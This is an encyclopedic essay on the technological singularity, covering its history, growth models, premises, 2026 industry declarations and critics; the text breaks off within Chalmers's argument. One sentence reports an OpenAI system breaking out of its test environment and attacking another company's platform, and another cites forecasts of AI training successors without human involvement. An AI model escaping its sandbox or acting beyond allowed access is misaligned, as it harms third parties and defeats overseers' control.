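# The claim that AI will bring abrupt, unfathomable change to civilisation: its assumptions and its critics

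## What the claim says and where it comes from

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes too fast or too strange for present models of the future to hold. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers had discussed the idea for decades before the Singularity Summits, a series of conferences held every year from 2006 to 2012, brought it to a larger public. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded the Summits with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, according to MIRI's page *Singularity Summit*. The first three meetings took place in the San Francisco Bay Area, and from 2009 the conference alternated between New York and the Bay Area. Later Summits lasted two days and had about 25 speakers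 and an audience of more than 800.

The first Summit was a one-day event on Saturday 13 May 2006 in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium, with free entry and about 1,800 seats. The publicity already contained more than one definition of the singularity. The most careful, in an event listing that michaelroyames (2006) posted on the website Upcoming, is an "event horizon" for technology forecasting, beyond which today's models of the future no longer give reliable answers. (In physics, an event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which no light escapes, so nobody outside can see in.) This definition, which includes nothing about speed, attributes the horizon to either strong AI, meaning a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level, or the enhancement of human intelligence.

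The press release defined the singularity differently, as the hypothesised creation of superintelligence, meaning minds far beyond the best human ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the institute and one of the day's speakers, forwarded the release to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006). In the same release, Kurzweil described a future period in which technological change is so rapid and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. The term was therefore being used for a limit on prediction, an invention and a pace of change.

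CNNMoney's *Readying a radical business plan* reported that Kurzweil told a keynote audience the twenty-first century would bring "more like 20,000 years of progress at today's rate", an average pace two hundred times that of 2006. He said machine intelligence would pass human intelligence within a few decades, causing a "rupture in the fabric of human history". After the rupture, he predicted, ageing and illness would be reversed, pollution, hunger and poverty would end, and nanotechnology would be able to make almost any physical product. These predictions are hard to reconcile with the event horizon in the listing, because if present models can't give reliable answers about what lies beyond it, they can't be used to promise an end to hunger.

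The Summit was a forum whose speakers did not defend a common thesis. At the first one, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave a talk called "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario", and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who doubted that people should want such a future, spoke on "Being good enough". Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, talked about self-driving cars and wrongly predicted that robots would drive reliably in cities by 2010. In 2007 the roboticist Rodney Brooks called his talk "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", a title that accepts the singularity but disputes that it will be abrupt. The science journalist John Horgan debated Kurzweil in 2008. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan counts Yudkowsky among the smart people whose beliefs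 he finds "preposterous". The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2011 that innovation had slowed down. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who had published his doubts about the singularity elsewhere in 2008, spoke in 2012 on the history of violence.

Many people now meet the idea in words written by Wikipedia's editors, which are stronger than any of the 2006 definitions: artificial superintelligence will "abruptly trigger runaway technological growth, resulting in unfathomable changes to human civilization". By September 2018, that sentence opened Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* (2018). In another saved copy, Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*, a footnote to the sentence cites the first pages of *Singularity Hypotheses*, a scholarly collection that Amnon Eden and James Moor published in 2012. The sentence combines a cause (superintelligence), a speed (abrupt, runaway), a scale (civilisation)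 and a claim about what people can know (unfathomable). Evidence for one of these need not be evidence for the others.

### Three ancestors and three schools

The parts of the claim have separate origins. In a 1958 tribute to his colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam did not mention intelligent machines in that sentence. The British mathematician I. J. Good contributed that part in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

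Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. In a 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, a transition past which the world becomes impossible to understand. In his widely read 1993 essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", perhaps in the blink of an eye.

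By the time of the second Summit, people were confusing different versions of the claim, and Yudkowsky used a talk there to separate them. He published the same division in September 2007 in an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He identified three schools of thought and, within each, distinguished a modest core claim from a strong one.

The school of accelerating change, whose best-known advocate is Kurzweil, starts from the observation that new technology helps people develop more technology. Change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago, so the change people have seen in their own lifetimes is a poor guide to how much to expect. The strong form of the claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new inventions, including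 AI, will arrive.

Vinge's school is the event horizon. Its core claim is that every human achievement so far came from human brains, and that a future with better brains will differ from the past in kind, not just in having new gadgets. The strong form holds that the future is absolutely unpredictable once superhuman minds exist, because an observer would have to be at least as intelligent as such a mind to know what it would do. In the same way, an observer would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, to know where it would move.

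Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that if technology can improve the intelligence that produces technology, a feedback loop forms in which each gain helps with the next. In the strong version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction past the critical point, and the process rapidly reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

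Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict a figure for 2099. The strong event horizon claim rules out any such prediction, because the forecaster would be trying to outguess a mind greater than his own. The strong intelligence explosion claim implies that the figure is wrong, because minds running at the speed of transistors would not keep to a pace set by human engineers. Yudkowsky criticised people who mixed the three views into what he called "Singularity paste".

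The objection has force, and Kurzweil's keynote is a fair example of the mixture, since it describes both smooth curves and a rupture. But the event horizon and the intelligence explosion conflict only in part. Someone can predict that progress will speed up enormously without knowing what it will produce. Only the word "absolutely" in the strong event horizon claim rules out such a prediction.

The essay also contains a test that is useful for everything that followed. Yudkowsky mentions an old definition of the singularity as the moment when technology develops at its fastest, just before it begins to slow, and rejects it because nothing follows from it. A thesis, on his account, needs premises and a conclusion that are separate from each other. (He is on weaker ground in crediting Vinge with the word, which Ulam had printed 25 years earlier.)

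### The shapes of growth

Vinge's phrase "exponential runaway" combines exponential growth with runaway growth, which a mathematician would keep separate. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so each doubling takes the same time. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth is the extreme and most discussed case, in which the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings occur before a definite date. That date is a finite-time singularity, the only sense of "singularity" in which anything becomes infinite.

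In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff gave the example of a research community of AI systems, as able as people, that works to increase its own speed. The first doubling takes four years. The next takes two, because the researchers now work twice as fast, and the ones after that take one year, then six months, and so on. The sum 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … never exceeds eight, so every doubling is over by the end of year eight. Solomonoff called this an "infinity point". The last column of the table follows his example. The other columns also start at 1 and reach 2 in year four.

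| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 8 | infinite |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 64 | no value |

The values in the super-exponential column double once in the first four years, twice in the next four and three times in the four after that. Their growth accelerates forever, but they are finite at every date, so acceleration alone does not produce a finite-time singularity.

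The exponential and hyperbolic columns both follow the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*, where *A* is the level of the technology and *k* is a constant. If the exponent *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *p* is even slightly above 1, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. The hyperbolic column uses *p* = 2 and *k* = 1/8, which gives *A* = 8/(8 − *t*). If *p* is below 1, the technology keeps improving but its percentage growth rate falls. Steady exponential growth is therefore the boundary between these two cases, and small differences in how strongly progress feeds on itself determine whether percentage growth falls or the technology reaches infinity at a finite date.

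Since no one expects a physical quantity to become infinite, a hyperbola can at best describe growth until some limit slows it, and anyone who uses one should explain when that will happen. The early years are also a poor guide to later growth. In year two of the example, the exponential curve is at 1.41 and the hyperbolic curve, which later overtakes it, is only at 1.33.

A pure exponential has no point at which it becomes abrupt. The "knee" of the curve, where it seems to turn from flat to steep, is an effect of how the curve is drawn. In the exponential column, every twenty-year stretch contains five doublings, a 32-fold rise. A plot of years 0 to 20 therefore looks identical to a plot of years 100 to 120 with the vertical axis rescaled, and the knee appears in the same place in both. Observers in year 20 and year 120 would both see a flat past and feel that a steep rise was just ahead.

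Abrupt change requires something more than exponential growth. The growth rate may rise, as it does in an intelligence explosion, or it may jump once to a higher level and stay there. Or a smoothly improving technology may cross a threshold that matters to people. A chess program, for example, can improve steadily for thirty years and still beat the world champion for the first time on a particular day. Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is a threshold of this kind. He expects machine intelligence to exceed the sum of human brainpower by a wide margin around then, but his curve continues smoothly through that date.

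### Five premises

The strongest form of the claim rests entirely on five premises. People who argue about the singularity often accept some and reject others without saying which.

1. AI can do the research that improves AI. This means more than writing code. Somebody, or something, has to choose the problems, design the experiments and judge the results. When AI contributes to the development of its successors the usual name is recursive self-improvement, and it can happen without any acceleration at all.
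2. The gains outrun the rising difficulty. Easy discoveries tend to come first. Better AI researchers must therefore get better faster than the remaining problems get harder, which is Yudkowsky's condition that each improvement should lead to more than one other. In the growth equation it is the question of whether *p* is above 1.
3. No other input holds progress back. Research on AI also takes chips, electricity, data and time for experiments to run, and the wider economy takes land, materials, machinery and human attention. A shortage of any one could set the pace however cheap thinking becomes.
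4. Capability spreads quickly through the economy. Economists call the spread of a technology into actual use diffusion, and it includes the changes in organisations, skills and rules that use requires.
5. The result is beyond forecasting. Present models fail here altogether, which is more than saying that they have wide margins of error.

An intelligence explosion, meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating because AI systems do the research, depends on the first three premises. It also depends on the absence of bottlenecks, but only within AI research. It could happen inside a few companies while hospitals, building sites and courts went on much as before. Rapid diffusion and the failure of forecasts are separate claims that need their own evidence.

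The event horizon depends on the last premise and on the existence of minds greater than human ones, however they come about. Engineers who built such minds after a century of slow work, without help from AI, would face the same barrier to prediction, if there is one. A proof that AI research cannot speed itself up would therefore not affect Vinge's argument. A good method of forecasting superhuman behaviour would undermine it, but would not affect Good's.

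The accelerating change version rests on a different set of assumptions again. Kurzweil's curves include periods when no machine did research, so he doesn't need to assume that research will be automated. He does need to assume that nothing will block the trend and that inventions will reach people, since his forecasts are about health, hunger and manufacturing. He also has to reject the premise that the future can't be forecast.

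In economists' version of the claim, output grows faster than any country has ever recorded. This version usually relies on AI that improves AI, in which case it requires the first four premises, and the premise that no input runs short must hold for the whole economy. The Wikipedia sentence, with its abrupt trigger and unfathomable consequences for civilisation, requires all five. A claim that rests on several premises cannot be more probable than the least probable of them, so strong evidence about automated coding, for example, supports the full sentence less than its supporters tend to think.

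### The declarations of 2026

In 2026 several leaders of the AI industry announced that the singularity had arrived or was close. Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock* recounts that Elon Musk posted in January that the world had entered it and that "2026 is the year of Singularity". In late July he repeated the claim, adding that AI was already superhuman at many things. That addition is defensible as a description of capability, but a pocket calculator is also superhuman at arithmetic. Musk's posts leave open what is supposed to follow, so by Yudkowsky's 2007 standard he is using the term without stating a thesis.

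Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind and had spoken about AI at the 2010 Summit, ended Google's developer conference in May by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". In an interview a few hours later, reported in Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity*, he said he took the word to mean "the era that we're in", and pointed to software agents that were beginning to work and to faster progress in parts of science and mathematics. A few months earlier, according to Digital Today's *Google DeepMind CEO says world at start of singularity, renews AGI vision*, he had called the singularity another way of expressing the arrival of full artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. These two explanations do not quite fit together, because the first refers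 to the present and the second to a milestone still ahead. His remarks in June, reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), support the second, since he thought people would realise ten years from now that they had been standing in the foothills.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in July. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, sets this beside Altman's 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", where the transformation unfolds gradually and each new capability soon becomes routine. On that view, people stay in control and daily life still looks normal during the singularity. Altman keeps Kurzweil's word but drops the abrupt rupture in the original claim. The same article includes a sceptic, Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group. An OpenAI system had just broken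 out of its test environment and attacked another company's platform, but it was pursuing a task that people had set, and people could still shut it down. For Jackson, a singularity would require AI that chooses its own goals and can sustain itself, a condition that is not among the five premises.

The most fully argued declaration came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In an October lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok, he said that the year had brought convincing evidence that the singularity "has now begun". Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports that he based his case on a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these make better AI possible. This extends Good's idea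 from AI research to science as a whole. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which carries the Reuters account of the lecture, instead explains the singularity as AI development that outpaces human control.

Clark did not mean that AI systems were already building their successors without people. In May, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he had put the chance that an AI system would train a more powerful successor with no human involved at about 60% by the end of 2028. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* noted in August that people at the laboratories were still choosing the research goals, checking the results and overseeing the computing infrastructure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids the word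 and prefers "the AI exponential", which taken literally describes a curve with no special point.

All of these men have founded or led companies that sell the technology, which is a reason to pay closer attention to their evidence than to their confidence. Their declarations also have strikingly little to do with the definition that the Summit's organisers offered in 2006. Clark used his lecture to present a company model's estimate of American output in 2030, which would be pointless if that year lay past an event horizon in prediction.

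## The case from accelerating history

The oldest argument for abrupt change is that change has kept getting faster throughout history, and it doesn't depend on the word of people who sell AI. On this argument, anyone who expects growth to continue at roughly today's pace is predicting the end of a pattern that has lasted for thousands of years, and ought to give a reason. Kurzweil's version traces inventions, while economists trace population and output back to the Stone Age. The economists' version is stronger because people can at least try to measure output, whereas a list of great inventions depends on who draws it up.

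### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law starts from the feedback loop in which technology helps people develop more technology, and adds that success attracts money, which speeds up development further. No single technology can grow this way for ever. As Kurzweil (2001) describes it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, each one follows an S-curve: a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling off as the method nears its limits. Another method then takes over, and the chain of S-curves adds up to continued exponential growth.

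His main evidence comes from computing. He plotted how much calculating speed $1,000 would buy on 49 machines from across the twentieth century, spanning five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits. The time this speed took to double fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966 and about one year by 2001, so the growth was faster than exponential.

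The essay includes a small model in which computing power is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power in use. These assumptions give ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, the percentage growth rate climbs too, and Kurzweil calls the result double exponential. Such growth is finite at every date, and Kurzweil says that growth rates "remain finite", however vertical the curve may look to the people living through it. He therefore expected very steep growth but no finite-time singularity.

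That conclusion depends on Kurzweil's assumption that power is directly proportional to knowledge, which sets the exponent *p* in the growth equation to exactly 1. He calls this assumption conservative because separate innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. If he had set *p* even slightly above 1, his model would have reached infinity at a definite date.

He derives dates from the curves by comparing computers with brains. He estimates that a human brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023, and as much as all human brains combined by about 2049. His best-known dates are 2029 for AI that can do anything a person can do and 2045 for the singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his remark that people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with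 machines.

The law is weakest in its assumption that a new method will be ready when the old one stalls. Nothing in the feedback loop guarantees this, and Kurzweil infers it from four such handovers in computing. Aviation is a counterexample. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) points out that the Boeing 747 entered service and people first walked on the Moon half a century ago, and that progress since then looks modest beside that of the half-century before. Even computing is still on the fifth of Kurzweil's methods, the integrated circuit. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace flat chips. Computing has kept getting cheaper, but largely because engineers run huge numbers of silicon circuits in parallel.

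### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer set out an economic version of the argument in a 1993 paper. He started from the fact that everybody can use an idea at once, unlike a field or a plough. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone shares them. For most of history, better technology did little for living standards, because extra food meant that more children survived. A larger population therefore produced more ideas, which increased the food supply and allowed the population to grow further. Under these conditions, the population's growth rate should rise with its size.

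Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the relationship as growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*, where *y* is the size of the population or economy, *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly size speeds up growth. *B* equals the earlier exponent *p* minus 1, so any value above zero leads to a finite-time singularity. Kremer fitted an equation of this type to population estimates covering a million years ago to 1960 and put *B* at about 1.2, so growth rates rose slightly more than in proportion to population.

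Kremer also had evidence that does not depend on guesses about Stone Age populations. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. By the time European ships reconnected them, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by population. The people of Flinders Island, the smallest of the five, had died out. The theory predicts this ranking, but five cases are few, and the places also differed in climate, crops and animals.

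### Friday 13 November 2026

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Mora and Amiot, found the same pattern three decades before Kremer. Their paper *Doomsday*, published in *Science* in November 1960, predicted that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), they reasoned that people differ from other animals because they communicate and cooperate, so crowding can speed up human population growth, whereas it would slow the growth of a rabbit population. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives their equation as d*N*/d*t* = *aN*^(1+*k*), with a best-fitting *k* of about 1, which makes the growth hyperbolic.

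The solution, as Mediafax's *Sfârșitul lumii, calculat pentru vineri, 13 noiembrie 2026* (2026) reproduces it, is

*N* = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the year. Since the exponent is almost 1, population doubles whenever the number of years left halves, as in Solomonoff's example. In 1960 about 66 years were left, so the next doubling takes 33 years and the one after that about 17. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people at mid-year.

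| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

For thirty years, the real population was ahead of this absurd-looking curve. As late as 1987, Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The curve overtook the real population in about 1993. On the predicted day, there were about 8.3 billion people, according to GeekWeek's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026).

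The growth rate departed from the formula much earlier than the totals did. In the formula, the annual rate is roughly one divided by the number of years left: 1.5% in 1960, 3% in 1993 and about 15% in 2020. The real rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), and had fallen below 1% by 2020. The acceleration therefore ended three years after the paper appeared, but the totals still seemed to confirm the formula for another three decades. This makes the growth rate the first thing to check in a forecast of runaway growth.

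Population stopped following the curve because greater wealth no longer led to more people. Population had surged because medicine, sanitation and better food kept more children alive. Once parents could expect their children to survive, they had fewer of them, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities, as Newsbomb's *Ο κόσμος θα τελειώσει σε δύο εβδομάδες, Παρασκευή και 13* (2026) explains. People went on having ideas and getting richer, but the equation did not account for their choice to have fewer children. When Roodman fitted his own model to population data that included the decades of falling birth rates, the median date for infinity moved to 2175.

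A commenter on a forum copy of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* saw little to ponder in the episode, since models of early growth naturally stop working at some point. That is reasonable for population, but the world economy, which is what matters for a claim about AI, slowed much less than the birth rate did.

### One curve or several jumps

Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, chose to study output for this reason. He also showed how acceleration follows from ordinary growth theory. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. A generation later, it has doubled all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills alone would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. The first generation added one unit to each input, but the second has four times as much output to reinvest,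 so it adds four. Each input rises from two units to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

Textbook models produce steady growth only because they assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, for reasons outside the model. If societies can instead invest in technology as they invest in factories, the theory implies that growth will accelerate. This is a serious point in favour of the historical argument, because those who expect steady growth must also justify their view.

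He then fitted an equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with random shocks to allow for plagues and wars. Over that period, annual output rose from about $1.6 billion to about $74 trillion in 1990 dollars. He estimated *B* at 0.55. The fit was close, with actual output mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of ten thousand simulated histories. In simulations running forward from 2019, the median path reached infinity in 2047, give or take 16 years.

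The essay *Hyperbolic growth* sets out a similar timetable, in which one doubling of output ends in 2025, the next takes ten years, the one after that takes five, and so on until doublings take a few months in 2043. A doubling between 2025 and 2035 requires growth of about 7% a year, but world output grew by a little under 4% a year from 2000 to 2019.

Roodman does not expect infinite output. The time inventions take to spread would be enough to keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. When his model included natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than it looks, and that AI is the most likely cause of another surge.

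Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of what his model predicts from earlier data alone, so the industrial revolution was a bigger break than smooth acceleration allows. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts.

Misses like these make sense if, as Hanson (1998) proposed in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economy grows exponentially for a long time and then switches to a much faster exponential. He estimated that it doubled about every 250,000 years while people hunted and gathered. Farming cut the doubling time to about 900 years and industry to about 15. Combinations of exponentials fitted two million years of output with an average error of under 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, though they had more parameters to adjust.

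Each switch made growth between 60 and 250 times faster. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson inferred in 2008 that another similar switch would leave the economy doubling every week to every month. His arithmetic is loose, since 15 years divided by 60 is three months and 15 years divided by 250 is three weeks. The shorter times fit his earlier paper, which estimated that industry would eventually settle at a doubling time of about six years. The economy doubled about nine times under hunting and seven times under farming, and had already doubled ten times under industry, so by that standard the next switch was overdue. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did before people appeared, the switch will come in about 2075.

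Hanson thinks only something that replaces human labour could cause such a jump, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries and no single industry is large enough. His argument therefore gives AI a specific role, which arguments from smooth curves do not. But his estimate of the next jump's size comes from two earlier jumps, which cannot show that there will be a third. Hanson also saw little sign that growth was speeding up in the figures since 1950, which puts him at odds with Kurzweil.

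*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) also finds jumps, but with linear growth between them. It studies total factor productivity, the output per unit of labour and capital combined, which is the usual measure of technical progress. This has risen by roughly the same amount each year, rather than the same percentage, and the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds the same linear pattern across countries and periods, and in professional forecasters' predictions. If this is right, ordinary progress is not building up to an explosion, and only a new jump could start one.

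Whether history looks like a smooth curve or a few jumps depends heavily on the período before 1500, for which the figures are poorest. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in a 2020 essay, "Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?", that the ancient estimates are too close to guesswork to show steady acceleration, and that one great change around the industrial revolution would explain the record about as well. The compilers of the most widely used population figures wrote, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Estimates of output are even less reliable. Roodman assumes an income of $400 a person in 10,000 BCE, and fills many of the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose along with population.

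Roodman replied by testing his result. He gave the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. When he lowered all the uncertain figures by the margin of error, the date for infinity moved from 2047 to 2050, and when he raised them it moved to 2043, so the result does not depend on whether the ancient world was richer or poorer than scholars think. But these changes shift all the old figures in the same direction, so they do not test whether growth sped up between, say, 5000 BCE and 1500 CE, which is what Garfinkel doubts. His objection still stands, and progress in AI does not affect it.

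### Charts that point to now

Kurzweil's most famous chart shows milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, with the time between events shrinking in a straight line on logarithmic scales. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected in 2006 that such a chart points to "now" whenever someone draws it. For example, events that happened 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years ago are separated by gaps of 9,000, 900, 90 and 9 years, which form a straight line towards the present on the same scales. Anyone who remembers recent events in more detail than distant ones will produce a list like this, so a chronicler in 1800 would have predicted the singularity for about 1800.

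Critics added that Kurzweil had chosen the events to suit himself. He answered in his 2005 book with fifteen lists from different sources, including an encyclopaedia and a natural history museum, which showed much the same line. This refutes that charge but not Kelly's objection, because the compilers all lived at about the same time and shared the same bias towards the recent past.

The economic series is less open to selective choice of data, since nobody picks which years have output. But the singularity dates projected from it have also tended to move later. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola, on data up to 2000, reached infinity in 2004. Roodman's preferred series gave a median date of 2031 with data up to 2000, and 2047 with data up to 2019.

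Hofstadter and the physicist Theodore Modis made related criticisms of the curves themselves. Hofstadter argued that the "knee" of an exponential is only an effect of how the curve is drawn. Kurzweil's best answer is that his dates come from comparing computers with brains and do not depend on a knee.

Modis argued that growth in nature follows S-curves, which look exponential in their early stages. The percentage growth rate of a standard S-curve falls in proportion to how much of its ceiling it has reached, so it still has 99% of its original growth rate at 1% of the ceiling and 90% at 10%. An observer with noisy data would hardly notice the slowdown. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he expects the next one to take over. He also says that the physical limits on computing are too distant to matter this century, which may be true, but a technology can stall long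 before it reaches a physical limit.

In 2021 Modis used the milestones to argue against the theory. He calculated that if they had been arriving exponentially faster, the previous twenty years should have produced about five events as important as the internet, nuclear energy or the discovery of the structure of DNA. He found none. AI that can converse, write software and do advanced mathematics has since become a strong candidate, so his count of none now looks too low. But one is still well short of five, and the exponential trend would require more than five by 2026.

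### The complexity brake

In 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different objection to the law in "The Singularity Isn't Near", an article for *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as faster hardware, and that writing this software would require a deep scientific understanding of how minds work. Such understanding does not accelerate, in their view, because the further scientists get into a system like the brain, the more special cases and specialised theories they need, and the harder each advance becomes. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake.

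Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that they had overestimated the problem. He argued that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, and that much of the brain's apparent complexity comes from repeated patterns. He also defended his law as a statistical one, comparing technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour is predictable even though the movement of a single molecule is not. Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, had recorded both arguments in their notes on a talk he gave five years earlier, along with his view that the limits on exponential growth are "not very limiting". The genome argument proves less than he wanted, because a short design can still be very hard to understand, and a brain also needs a body and years of experience.

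From 2023 to 2026, engineers got broad abilities from language models by training them on vast amounts of text, while neuroscience still could not explain how the brain produces those abilities. Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong that the software had to wait for a science of the mind. Nor did the progress come from copying the brain's design, which Kurzweil had called the most compelling route.

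The same progress changed Hofstadter's mind. He had long believed that machines with anything like human understanding were very far off, but in a 2023 interview he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon leave people far behind. His reversal is good evidence that informed sceptics had underestimated what machines could do, though it has no bearing on his criticism of the charts.

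It can still be argued that growth will slow because ideas are getting harder to find across science in general. Chipmakers, for example, have to spend more and more to keep Moore's law going. Roodman answers that a growing economy can also afford more and more research. He uses an exponent to describe how quickly ideas get harder to find, and estimates it at about −3 from American data for 1930 to 2015. In his illustrative model, the explosive tendency disappears only if the exponent is below −9. This is a wide margin, but the model also assumes that output feeds back into every input, including people.

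### The missing link

The assumption that richer societies have more children failed in the 1960s, and it is the weakest part of the historical argument. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, explains in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that in the most plausible models, ideas get harder to find, so even steady growth needs an ever larger supply of researchers. If richer societies have more children, that supply grows faster and faster, and so does the economy, but otherwise the acceleration stops. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this fits the historical record, in which world growth sped up for ten thousand years and then income per person in the leading economies grew at a constant rate for about 150 years.

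AI would have to do the work of researchers to restart the feedback loop between output and ideas that ran from Stone Age farmers to the twentieth century. A society with such machines could get more ideas by spending its extra output on more machines, without needing more births. The loop would also run much faster than before, because a factory can make chips in far less time than parents can raise a child. History is a reason to expect acceleration if that happens. But we can't learn from it whether machines can take over enough of the work, because in every earlier century the researchers were people.

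## The case from AI that improves AI

The idea that machines could take over research and cause runaway progress is older than the growth models economists now use to examine it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966, usually dated to 1965) held that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine far surpassed people at all intellectual work, including the design of machines. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

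If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, the best successor it can design will be better than anything people could have designed, including the machine itself. The same reasoning applies to every later machine. Each machine is therefore better than the one before, but this does not guarantee an explosion, because the improvements could keep shrinking. The sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, for example, rises for ever but never passes 1. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow depends on an unstated premise about the size of the improvements.

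### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, identified that premise in a paper that grew out of an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument, which holds unless what he calls a defeater gets in the way, runs:

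1. Before long, people will create AI.
2. Soon after AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Soon after AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive in the same broad span of time.

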